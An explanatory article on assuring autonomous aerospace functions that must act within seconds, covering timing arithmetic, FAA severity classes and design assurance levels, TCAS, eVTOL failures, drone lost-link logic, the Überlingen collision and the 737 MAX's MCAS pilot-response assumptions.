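# Assuring Autonomous Aerospace Systems That Must Act Within Seconds: Scenarios, Failures and Requirements

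## What is a time-critical autonomous system, and what does it mean to assure one?

A function aboard an aircraft or spacecraft is time-critical when there is so little time to act that waiting for a person or a second opinion can itself cause the loss. Avoiding a mountainside, avoiding another aircraft and landing on the Moon can all be time-critical. The term describes the situation more than the equipment, since the same autopilot may have many minutes to deal with a fault high over an ocean but two seconds just above a runway.

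An incident over Arizona in May 2016 shows how quickly an autonomous system may have to act. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned him of the altitude just before 11,000 feet and told him to pull up at around 8,000. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, saw the danger at 12,500 feet and radioed him three times to recover, but could not move the student's controls. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

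### Time available and response time

Time available runs from the first detectable sign of danger to the last moment when action can still prevent a loss. Response time is the time a system or person needs to sense, decide and begin to act. When response time exceeds time available, the loss occurs even if the decision was right.

A braking car illustrates the calculation. If it is moving at 14 meters per second (about 50 kilometers per hour) and hard braking slows it by 7 meters per second every second, it needs 14 meters to stop. When a fallen tree comes into view 42 meters ahead, the car can travel another 28 meters before it must brake, so the time available is two seconds. A driver who takes one second to respond stops 14 meters short of the tree. A driver who takes two and a half seconds, perhaps because he first asks his passenger what the object is, hits it at about 10 meters per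 second. At double the speed, the car needs 56 meters to stop, so it would hit the tree even if the driver braked immediately.

The deadline therefore falls before the collision, sometimes well before it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. They define the *safe set* as the states from which some available control action can keep a vehicle within its safety limits from then on. This set is smaller than the set of states in which the vehicle is breaking no safety limit. The time available to act ends when the vehicle leaves the safe set.

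### Automatic, autonomous and learned functions

People in the field disagree about what "autonomous" means. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), defines an autonomous aerospace system as one with the authority to pursue goals within limits that people have set, with little or no outside control. An automatic function only carries out a prescribed response to prescribed conditions, as an autopilot does when it holds an altitude. A lunar lander that picks its own touchdown point among boulders has more room for choice, and most engineers would call it autonomous.

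The boundary is blurred, and for time-critical functions it matters less than whether the function is allowed to act. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners detects nearby traffic and may advise the pilots to climb or descend, but the pilots fly the maneuver, so AIAA classes it as a decision aid. Auto GCAS can do only a few things and follows fixed rules, but it takes the controls and for a few seconds has more authority than the pilot.

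"Learned" describes where a function's behavior came from. Engineers write the rules of a conventional function by hand. For a learned function, a training procedure adjusts a mathematical model, often a neural network, until its outputs fit a body of data. A learned function need not be autonomous, since it may only label objects on a pilot's display, and many autonomous systems use no machine learning.

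### Verification, validation, certification and assurance

Engineers often use these four words interchangeably, which causes much confusion. Imagine, for example, a ground-avoidance system whose specification requires the pull-up to begin within half a second of a predicted collision.

*Verification* establishes whether the system meets its requirements. Here it means showing, by test or analysis, that the pull-up begins within half a second under all the specified conditions. *Validation* establishes whether the system meets the real need. If real dives leave only a third of a second to begin the pull-up, the system can pass verification and still fly into the ground, because the requirement was wrong. *Certification* is an authority's decision that the system complies with the applicable legal and design standards.

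*Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system works as intended and that its hazards are acceptably controlled. Verification and validation supply much of the evidence, which a certifying authority relies on. Assurance comes in degrees and can weaken after the system is certified.

*Design-time assurance* comes from analysis, review and testing before the system is used. *Operational assurance* covers the system in its real operating conditions, including what people or other systems monitor and maintain during use. AIAA observes that established aerospace processes concentrate on the design phase, but that safety also depends on demonstrated performance.

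Even the best design-time argument depends on certain conditions. The Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the main guidance on such arguments for large airplanes in the United States. Where a rule requires a failure to be extremely improbable, the circular asks for convincing evidence on three suppositions: that the manufacturer builds the airplane to the approved design, that crews operate it by the approved procedures, and that mechanics maintain it as approved. A ground-avoidance system with an outdated terrain map may not meet these suppositions even if none of its parts is broken. Operational assurance has to catch such cases. One technique, run-time assurance, does part of the checking on board, using a trusted monitor that can override a less trusted function during flight.

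### Severity, probability and design assurance levels

How much assurance a system needs depends on what its failure would do. Under the FAA's method, a manufacturer lists the functions of the airplane and its systems and works out what would happen if each one were lost or malfunctioned. The manufacturer then assigns each resulting *failure condition* to a severity class. The class determines how rare the condition must be and how rigorously engineers must develop the software and hardware that could contribute to it.

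| Severity class | Typical effect | How often it may occur | Average probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less (reference value only) | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
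| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The FAA traces the figure of 10⁻⁹, one in a billion flight hours, to rough estimates by British regulators working on the Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ for all system causes together. Checking every hazard against a shared ceiling proved impractical, so they assumed that an airplane had no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the ceiling, or 10⁻⁹.

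A fleet of 1,000 airplanes of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would accumulate 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would occur, on average, 0.09 times in those hours, which fits the FAA's verbal definition of a condition that is not expected to occur in the life of the fleet. A hundred such conditions would together produce about nine catastrophes. The FAA states that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because airplanes designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

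The number is not sufficient by itself either. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability, and a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not help if experience indicates that the failure can occur. If a failure is dangerous only in certain phases of flight, such as landing, the manufacturer must meet the target for that phase, as a probability per flight, and may not average the risk over hours of cruise. This rule matters especially for functions that work for only a few seconds per flight.

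Time also affects the severity class. An autopilot fault that is a nuisance at 35,000 feet, where the pilots have time to disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand, may be catastrophic at 50 feet. The FAA lets a manufacturer count on the crew to reduce the effects of a failure if the crew can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. Current practice depends heavily on this allowance. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA, notes that safety assurance relies on handing authority from the automation to a human.

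These classes and numbers apply to large civil airplanes. Military operators weigh risk against the mission and sometimes accept the loss of an uncrewed vehicle, so a target of 10⁻⁹ does not necessarily apply to a fighter, a small drone or a lunar lander.

The letters in the last column of the table are *design assurance levels* (DALs). For software, they run from A for catastrophic failures to E for those with no effect, as *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes. Nobody can test a complex system in every state it might enter, so engineers instead show that they worked in a way likely to find and remove mistakes. The levels require more of this work when a mistake would have worse consequences. The standard DO-178C sets out the work for airborne software. It covers planning, development, verification, quality assurance and the control of successive versions,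 according to the European regulator's counterpart guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. Compliance with DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B, was the main route to approval for airliner software for about two decades, according to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*.

The software levels in the table govern the rigor of development and are not measured failure rates, so level A does not mean that software fails once in a billion hours. DO-178C rules out using the levels as if they were hardware failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes that passage in its case against such numbers. Metal parts corrode and fatigue, and statistics gathered from many parts can predict how often one will break. Software does not wear out, and every copy contains the same defects. The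 paper gives the example of a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs, where the counter can hold no number above 65,535. The program works 65,535 times in a row and fails on the next run, which could not have been predicted from its record of success.

Ladkin and Littlewood, whom Daniels and Tudor set out to answer, argue that probability does apply to software because nobody knows when a program will meet an input that makes it fail, so its failures are random for practical purposes. IEC 61508, a safety standard used in other industries, accepts statistical methods for software. But this argument, if it succeeds, supports measuring a failure rate by running the software under realistic conditions, not inferring one from the level. The computer scientist John Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*, calls the underlying problem a conundrum because the safety targets are probabilities,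 while the work done on software aims to show correctness, and it is unclear how an amount of that work translates into a probability.

### Acting too late and acting without need

A time-critical function can go wrong by acting too late or not at all, or by acting when there was no need. The FAA's definition of failure covers both loss of function and malfunction. Its example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can push a low-flying airplane into the ground. The software may be complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict windshear.

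Both errors can occur when every part is working. Suppose the car has an automatic brake that engages 14 meters from an obstacle, the last possible moment on a dry road. On a wet road, where braking might slow the car by only 5 meters per second each second, it needs almost 20 meters to stop and hits the tree. An engineer can move the trigger out to 30 meters. The brake then works in the rain, but it also engages when a driver has seen the tree and is about to steer around it, and the car behind may not stop in time. Better sensors can reduce both errors. With the same sensors, moving the trigger reduces one error but increases the other.

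Warnings involve the same trade-off. The FAA asks that a warning come early enough for the airplane and its crew to prevent the catastrophe, but it also asks designers to keep false indications to a minimum, which is easier when the warning triggers later.

Where to set the trigger depends on how much harm each error does, which varies widely between functions. An unnecessary pull-up in a fighter at a safe height may waste a few seconds of a training flight. The trigger is much harder to set for a system that destroys rockets when they stray off course, because acting too late can kill people on the ground and acting without need destroys a healthy rocket and everything aboard.

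## Which situations in flight and space leave only seconds to decide?

Most decisions in a flight can wait a minute or more. Alves and colleagues worked through three scenarios for an automated system that would replace one of two pilots. In the first, a tube that feeds the airspeed indicator clogs while the plane is cruising at 35,000 feet, and later ice forms. In the second, the controller switches the landing to another runway during the approach to Phoenix. In the third, the co-pilot is incapacitated and there is no alternate airport within 25 miles. In all three, the crew has time to run a checklist, look up a chart or call the controller, and even in the emergency the remaining pilot can scan the ground for a landing site.

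They also examined critical events within each scenario: a procedure change due to weather, a runway change, and the failure of a sensor, part of the automation or another system. None of these events requires a decision within seconds unless the aircraft is close to something it could hit, or is moving so fast that it soon will be.

### Terrain and other aircraft

An airliner flying level at 130 meters per second (about 250 knots) toward a ridge 300 meters above it needs roughly 11 seconds to clear the top if it accelerates upward at half of gravity's acceleration. The pilots must therefore start to pull up about 1.4 kilometers before the ridge. A system with a terrain map could detect the ridge minutes earlier, but aircraft in mountain valleys often point at ridges and then turn away, so the time to decide starts only when the danger can be distinguished from normal flying. That usually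 leaves tens of seconds in an airliner and a few in a low-flying fighter. Airliner pilots fly the escape themselves after a warning, while an automatic system, Auto GCAS, flies it on the F-16 and, since late 2019, on the F-35, according to Hook and Skoog in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*.

Regulators have accepted two systems for converging aircraft, TCAS and its successor ACAS X, which Katz and colleagues (2025) cover in a survey of the field. The FAA calls TCAS a "last-resort" system, the Flight Safety Foundation reports. TCAS issues advice to climb or descend, called a *resolution advisory*, when the estimated time to a collision drops below a threshold. SKYbrary's *TCAS II RAs during parallel approaches due to tau–cap mechanism* (2023), a technical paper by the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, gives thresholds from 15 seconds near the ground to 35 seconds at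 cruising heights. Pilots have less time than that to respond, because the maneuver itself takes time. If they need 300 feet of extra height and climb at 25 feet per second, the climb takes 12 seconds, so a 15-second threshold would leave them three seconds to respond.

TCAS estimates the time to collision, called *tau*, by dividing the distance between the aircraft by the rate at which that distance is shrinking. On an exact collision course, tau is correct. If two aircraft on straight courses will miss each other by a distance *m*, at a relative speed *v*, and *T* is the true time to their closest approach, then

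tau = T + (m/v)² / T.

For example, two aircraft might pass one nautical mile apart at a relative speed of 240 knots, or one nautical mile every 15 seconds. A minute before closest approach, tau (range divided by closing speed) is 64 seconds, which is close to the true time. Tau falls to its minimum of 30 seconds when 15 seconds remain. It then rises to 50 seconds when five seconds remain, although the aircraft are still getting closer.

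A rising tau shows that the aircraft will probably miss each other, and TCAS uses it to suppress needless advisories. But if one aircraft turned toward the other at that point, TCAS would alert too late. Its designers therefore stopped tau from rising once the aircraft are within 1.7 nautical miles of each other. This protects against a late turn, but it also causes TCAS to occasionally issue advisories to two aircraft flying properly toward parallel runways, typically about one nautical mile apart horizontally and 600 feet vertically. Some pilots have abandoned their landings as a result. Such an advisory is a *nuisance activation*, an unnecessary intervention by a system that is working as designed.

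The 1.7 miles is based on the protection distance at cruising heights, 1.1 nautical miles. The same calculation with the distance used near the ground, 0.2 nautical miles, would give only about 0.3 miles. EUROCONTROL explains that the designers kept a single value, and held tau down instead of filtering on miss distance directly, because they did not want to change code they had already verified. One result of keeping that code was a less precise filter.

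The pilots cannot make up for this. EUROCONTROL tells them to follow every advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, even if they believe it is unnecessary, because no one can reliably tell whether it was necessary until the data are analysed later.

### The runway

Before each take-off, airline crews calculate a decision speed, above which they will normally continue even if an engine fails. If that speed is 140 knots and the airplane is gaining 4 knots every second, a warning at 130 knots leaves the captain two and a half seconds to decide whether to stop. Each second of hesitation uses about 70 meters of runway. The captain risks either taking off in an airplane that cannot fly or stopping too late and running a sound airplane off the end of the runway, perhaps because of a minor warning.

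The decision to go around, which means giving up a landing and climbing away, is less evenly balanced. Alves and colleagues propose a rule that an automated system must declare a missed approach if the approach is unstable, something obstructs the runway, the airplane has no landing clearance, the crew cannot see the runway environment by the decision height, or the airplane is not in a position to touch down safely in the right zone. An approach counts as stable only if, among other things, the airspeed is no more than 20 knots above the reference landing speed and the airplane is descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute.

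At that maximum sink rate, an airplane at 200 feet, a common decision height, is 12 seconds from the ground. If a truck drives onto the runway when the airplane is at 100 feet, six seconds remain, and the engines need some of that time to respond and the airplane to pull up. The rule correctly requires the system to go around in this case, but it sets no time limit, so a system that took eight seconds to recognize the truck would still satisfy it. A needless go-around usually only burns extra fuel and delays the flight. Crews can therefore go around when in doubt, an option the captain on the take-off run does not have.

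### Loss of control or lift at low height

An airplane that loses all its lift at 300 feet reaches the ground in a little over four seconds. On June 14, 2026, a skydiving plane in Missouri began a gradual left turn during its initial climb, and the turn steepened until the wings were almost vertical. Wings at that angle hold up almost none of an airplane's weight, even with the engine running normally. The plane hit a field nose down, killing all 12 people aboard. The investigators' preliminary report found no sign of engine failure and did not establish a cause, according to WTOP News' *Investigators find no evidence of engine failure in fiery crash* (2026).

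Electric vertical take-off and landing (eVTOL) aircraft, the designs behind most proposed air taxis, can also leave only seconds to respond when a propeller fails. In a hover, only their propellers hold them up, and flight control computers must constantly divide the thrust among the propellers. Britain's air accident authority, the AAIB (2024), investigated an August 2023 accident at Cotswold Airport in England involving a prototype with eight propellers. The aircraft was hovering at 30 feet with nobody aboard, and the remote pilot had switched off one motor to test how it flew without it. As the aircraft began to move forward, a blade came off another propeller. Three seconds later, the aircraft hit the ground at 19 feet per second, about twice the rate its landing gear could absorb.

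Those figures give a rough estimate of the missing thrust. An aircraft that accelerates steadily from rest to 19 feet per second in three seconds falls about 29 feet, which agrees with the height of the hover. That acceleration is about a fifth of gravity's, so the remaining propellers were still holding up about four fifths of the weight on average.

In those three seconds, the computers correctly restarted the motor that the pilot had switched off and kept the aircraft roughly level. However, for the first second the control software overestimated the broken propeller's speed, because the motor's own electronics had started the shutdown. During that second, the software slowed two healthy propellers to keep the aircraft under control. Meanwhile, the broken propeller's imbalance had broken its mounting, which tore the wiring. As designed, the computers commanded a third propeller to stop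 when they no longer received its tilt angle, and counted a fourth propeller's speed as zero when they lost contact with it.

The designers had planned for the loss of one motor, but not for a loss that also damaged the wiring to others. The AAIB traces the blade's release to a failed adhesive bond. The recorded data contained no sign of trouble beforehand, so nobody watching could have been warned. The manufacturer listed 36 improvements, including changes to the flight control software, wire routing and production quality.

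Without power, an airplane can glide and a helicopter can *autorotate*, letting the air that rushes up through the rotor keep it turning. Winged eVTOLs can generally glide once they are flying on their wings, but very few can autorotate, according to the trade publication The Air Current. The FAA's final criteria for the Joby JAS4-1 air taxi require a controlled emergency landing, by gliding, autorotation or "an equivalent means," after any failure that leaves too little thrust to continue safely. The FAA's *Type Certification* (2025), an advisory circular for this class of aircraft, repeats the phrase but does little to explain it, as The Air Current points out. In a hover at 30 feet, an eVTOL cannot glide and a parachute would have almost no time to open, so the aircraft has to rely on its remaining propellers and on landing gear strong enough for the impact.

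The exposure lasts until the wings carry the aircraft's weight. The manufacturer Eve Air Mobility (2026) calls the transition from vertical lift to forward flight one of the most critical aspects of eVTOL flight. Its prototype made a first partial transition in August 2026, at 27 knots and no higher than 90 feet. Scientific American's *An electric air taxi passes its hardest test* reports that Vertical Aerospace, which built the aircraft that crashed at Cotswold, flew a full transition and back with a pilot aboard in April 2026.

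Automation can detect such failures much faster than a person. In simulations in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025), software on a small four-rotor drone diagnosed a broken propeller in 0.184 seconds by comparing the estimated loss of thrust with a threshold. Steadying the drone in roll and pitch took nearly three more seconds, and it kept spinning almost twice per second. Detection took only about a sixteenth of the recovery time, so a faster computer would have saved little time.

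### A drone that loses its radio link

A lost radio link leaves a drone flying normally with nobody in command. More aircraft will depend on such links. In the United States, eight pilot projects in 26 states are trying out air taxis, cargo aircraft and other new types, according to eVTOL Insights' *Digital Magazine April 2026* (2026). AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026) reports that one of the projects completed its first remotely piloted cargo demonstration on August 31.

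Neogi, Young and Dill, in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, describe a NASA system for small drones that chooses among five responses: return to base, land at the nearest prepared site, land at the nearest unprepared site, land or end the flight immediately, or hold position. It chooses using a lookup table and logic that engineers fixed in advance, without machine learning.

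The time a drone has to respond to a lost link depends on where it is. One that can hover over an empty field may have minutes, until its battery runs low. One flying at 15 meters per second toward a crowd 45 meters away would reach it in three seconds, and needs part of that time to confirm that the link is lost and to brake. It has to confirm the loss because reacting to every brief dropout would make it land or turn back repeatedly, sometimes putting it in a worse place than the one it was heading for.

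The choice gets harder when there are two problems at once. If the battery is also failing, returning to base may be the wrong response even though it suits the lost link. Neogi and colleagues warn against simply choosing the response that lowers total risk the most. In their example, a response that reduces one hazard from catastrophic to major may be preferable to one that lowers total risk further, but mostly by reducing a hazard that could never have killed anyone. Somebody has to set these priorities before the flight because the pilot cannot be asked during it.

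### Landing, docking and launch

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. Controllers on Earth cannot help with a Mars landing because it is over before they learn that it has begun. During a Moon landing, a reply from Earth arrives at least 2.6 seconds after the event that prompted it. If a lander's engine stops 30 meters above the Moon, where gravity is a sixth of Earth's, the lander hits the surface about six seconds later at 10 meters per second.

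A lunar lander with a working engine can hover while its software looks for a clear spot, but this uses propellant from a small reserve. With an exhaust speed of 3,000 meters per second, each minute of hovering burns about 3 percent of the lander's mass. Onboard software makes the last decisions unless the lander is crewed, in which case the astronauts can take part.

Docking happens much more slowly. A spacecraft closing at 10 centimeters per second takes 50 seconds to cover the last five meters, and it can normally stop or back away if something looks wrong. Mission planners put holding points along the approach for this reason, and a crew or a ground controller can usually order a retreat. But if the thrusters slow the spacecraft by one centimeter per second each second, it needs half a meter to stop. Within the last half meter, which is the most delicate part of the maneuver, it can no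 longer avoid contact.

A rocket cannot wait in flight while someone decides what to do. The danger to people below depends on where the pieces would land if its engines stopped now, and this point moves far faster than the rocket does. Ignoring air and the curve of the Earth, an object thrown upward at 45 degrees at 2 kilometers per second lands about 400 kilometers away. If the rocket is gaining 30 meters per second every second, that landing point moves forward by about 12 kilometers each second and would reach a town 36 kilometers ahead in three seconds. A safety officer on the ground or, on many American launches, an automatic system aboard decides whether to end the flight.

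### Satellite conjunctions, where there is time

A *conjunction*, the operators' term for a dangerously close pass between two satellites, happens faster than any of the situations above. At 10 kilometers per second, a satellite 10 meters long passes a given point in a thousandth of a second. Yet operators usually have hours or days to decide, because orbits are regular enough to predict the conjunction well in advance.

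Acting early also takes a much smaller change in speed. If a satellite changes its speed along its orbit by one centimeter per second, after 12 hours it is 1.3 kilometers from where it would have been, having drifted at an average of about three centimeters per second. To move the same distance with a minute left, it would need a change of about 22 meters per second, roughly 2,000 times as much.

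With that much time, an operator can wait for better tracking data, compare predictions from separate sources, call the owner of the other satellite and have a colleague check the planned maneuver against the rest of the traffic. If the software crashes, people can restart it. The operator therefore has to prove that the process as a whole catches dangerous approaches and corrects its mistakes before the deadline, even if a single computer run is wrong. A last-second system has to be right on its first attempt, with the sensors and computing power it has at that moment, and the proof must exist before the system is needed.

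Software can also make the decision in orbit. SpaceX's Starlink satellites plan their own avoidance maneuvers, which makes sense because the fleet receives far more warnings than people could review. The reason for automating is the number of decisions rather than a shortage of time, and an engineer can usually still inspect a sample of them before the satellites move. A fresh cloud of debris or another satellite's unannounced maneuver can leave much less time.

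| Situation | Typical time available | Who decides today | Safe waiting state? | Worst result of a missed action | Worst result of a needless action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain ahead | A few seconds (low-flying fighter) to tens of seconds (airliner) | Pilots after a warning; Auto GCAS on some fighters | No | Crash into the ground | Injuries from a sudden pull-up, or a conflict with other traffic |
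| Converging aircraft | Less than 15 to 35 seconds | Pilots, following TCAS | No | Midair collision | A new conflict with another aircraft |
| Rejecting a take-off | Up to a few seconds | Captain | No | Take-off in an airplane that cannot fly | High-speed overrun |
| Going around | About 12 seconds or less below 200 feet, at the fastest stable descent | Pilots | Only after climbing away | Crash on or near the runway | Usually fuel and delay; rarely a traffic conflict |
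| Loss of control or lift at low height | About 1 to 4 seconds | Pilot; control computers in eVTOLs | No | Fatal crash | A correction that itself upsets the aircraft |
| Drone without radio link near people | Seconds in motion, minutes in a hover | Preset onboard rules | Often, until the battery runs low | Impact with people or another aircraft | Forced landing in a dangerous place |
| Powered descent to the Moon or Mars | Seconds near the surface | Onboard software; also the crew, if there is one | Very briefly, at the cost of propellant | Loss of the lander and any crew | Loss of the lander through an early engine cutoff |
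| Last meters of docking | Tens of seconds | Onboard software or crew; ground can often intervene | Yes, until just before contact | Collision that punctures a crewed station | A retreat that wastes propellant or disturbs the station |
| Rocket leaving its safe corridor | A few seconds | Onboard system or ground safety officer | No | Debris on a populated area | Destruction of a healthy rocket |
| Satellite conjunction | Hours to days | Operators, sometimes with onboard software | Yes, while better data can still arrive | Collision and a cloud of debris | Wasted propellant, or a move toward another object |

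The times are orders of magnitude and depend on speed, height and equipment.

### Four marks of a situation that needs stronger assurance

The fast cases differ from the slow one in how many chances remain to catch a wrong decision. They are not necessarily more severe, since a satellite collision can be as serious as the loss of a lander. Four features of a situation remove chances to catch a wrong decision.

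Whether a situation leaves too little time depends on who would correct the mistake. Twelve seconds may be enough for a pilot who is already watching the runway but far too little for one who must first work out what the automation is doing.

A vehicle has *no safe pause* when it cannot stop and wait without danger. A docking spacecraft can wait safely at a holding point and a drone can hover over a field, but an airliner near a ridge must keep moving, so doing nothing is itself a decision. Designers can sometimes create a pause, for example by adding a holding point or carrying more propellant, and this may be easier than making the decision more reliable.

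*An irreversible action* is one that the system cannot undo if it turns out to be wrong. A crew that goes around can come back for another landing, but a captain who rejects a take-off at high speed cannot resume it, and a lander that shuts off its engine too early cannot try the landing again. Irreversibility mainly makes needless actions more dangerous, and the lack of a pause makes missed actions more dangerous, so a situation with both has no safe default.

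*No independent check* is easy to overlook when there is a person in the cockpit or a second computer aboard. A check is independent only if it can notice the mistake by other means and correct it in time. Pilots see the TCAS advisory and fly the maneuver, but EUROCONTROL's advice implies that they cannot judge whether it is needed. Two computers running the same software on the same sensor data are not an independent check either, because they will produce the same wrong answer.

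A rocket that appears to be leaving its corridor has all four marks. The time available may be three seconds, the engines cannot pause, and destruction is final. A person on the ground could in principle check the decision, but only against tracking data that may be a second or two old and may come from the same faulty source. The developer must therefore show before launch that the system will destroy a rocket that is really off course and leave a healthy one alone, even after a sensor has failed.

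A drone that loses its link while hovering over an empty field has only one of the marks at first, because the pilot can no longer check what it does. It has minutes of battery left and can wait, and the pilot can cancel a flight home if the link returns. Simple, well-tested rules may be enough in this case. If the same drone is over a crowded street with a nearly empty battery, it has seconds to choose a landing place, cannot wait, and will not be able to take off again. An approval based on the empty field would not cover the crowded street, even though the drone and its software are the same.

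## When is a person too slow to be the backup?

Manufacturers often rate a failure as less severe because they expect the crew to step in. That expectation holds only if the pilot has time to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, choose a response and carry it out.

Training can make the last step, the pilot's physical response, very fast. Understanding the problem is harder to speed up because it depends on what the instruments show, and a single fault can make several of them wrong at once. An assessment that allows, say, four seconds for the whole sequence may estimate the physical response correctly but badly underestimate the time needed for diagnosis.

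The automation in this section (TCAS, the 737 MAX's MCAS and emergency autoland) follows fixed rules and does not use machine learning.

### Five seconds to follow an advisory

TCAS leaves the pilot little to do except act, because a voice announces the danger and a display shows how fast to climb or descend. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) reports that TCAS times its advisories on the assumption that the pilot starts to respond after five seconds and then accelerates up or down at 0.25 g.

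A standard advisory specifies a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Accelerating upward at a quarter g, the airplane reaches that rate in about three seconds. If the other aircraft is 25 seconds away when the advisory sounds, a pilot who responds in the expected five seconds climbs about 460 feet. Each further second of delay reduces the climb by 25 feet, so a pilot who takes ten seconds climbs about 335 feet.

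Real pilots often do worse than assumed. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski classified only 38 percent of advisories in European radar data as followed. The underlying study, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, covered 1,176 advisories over a year, all longer than eight seconds. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by the international associations of controllers (IFATCA) and pilots, reports that the aircraft moved in the direction opposite to the advisory in 34 percent of cases.

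Some of these crews complied, but late. Drozdowski and Michalski found much better compliance 12 seconds after the advisory, although pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. Near the ground, where the threshold can be 15 seconds, a pilot who starts to climb after 12 seconds can gain less than 40 feet in the remaining three.

These figures do not show how much danger the crews were in. Londner and Moss cite an American analysis in which 51 percent of advisories went to aircraft safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. American crews may also decline an advisory if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL conceded that its study was "not well placed" to measure the effect on safety, but it did find cases in which a wrong response left much less vertical separation.

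Simulations of TCAS have usually applied the same model of the pilot to every encounter. Londner and Moss used radar records of 80,955 encounters to estimate how the chance that a pilot responds varies with circumstances such as the airplane's vertical speed. When they put these estimates into simulations of dangerous encounters, they found that the standard models may understate the risk of collision.

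One remedy is to let the autopilot fly the advisory. Airbus offers this on some of its aircraft, and SESAR, Europe's air traffic research program, has studied extending it to other manufacturers' aircraft. The pilot then supervises the maneuver, and the five-second assumption matters only if the autopilot fails to respond.

### Überlingen: two instructions at once

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend, and the controller then repeated his instruction. Both airplanes were descending when they collided 36 seconds after the advisories,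 and all 71 people aboard died.

The Tupolev's crew noticed the danger and had time to climb, but they had to choose between two conflicting instructions, each reasonable on its own. Under their operating manual, the controller's instructions were the main protection against collision and TCAS was an addition. The controller could not see the TCAS advisories on his screen, and TCAS cannot take spoken instructions into account. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent about 13 seconds before the collision, too late to help.

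A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan 17 months earlier, when a Boeing 747 captain followed a controller's instruction to descend despite an advisory to climb. In its guidance, IATA, the airlines' trade association, now tells pilots to follow the advisory even if a controller has instructed otherwise. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to direct that aircraft until the risk of collision has passed.

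The rule settles the choice before the flight, when there is time to think about it. It also means that a controller can no longer correct a bad advisory. The rule is still sensible when the two aircraft coordinate their advisories automatically, because a pilot who departs from an advisory may fly into the other aircraft's path.

### The 737 MAX: four seconds on paper

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined how Boeing had assessed MCAS.

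As NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes, the original MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from either of the two angle-of-attack sensors could activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse it with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

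Boeing rated an unintended activation as "major," two classes below catastrophic. The rating relied on the crew responding quickly. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the failure within one second and react within three more, according to the news site ThePrint. Accounts that give the assumption as three seconds appear to leave out the one second allowed for recognition.

Boeing had evidence that this could be too optimistic. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic because he could not stop the airplane from gaining too much speed. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the episode. Boeing's internal records repeatedly mentioned this slow response and listed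 about four seconds as typical, but Boeing never gave that information to the FAA.

In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and let it act at lower speeds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments for the new version. The NTSB, however, records that pilots did a new simulator evaluation, which left the rating unchanged.

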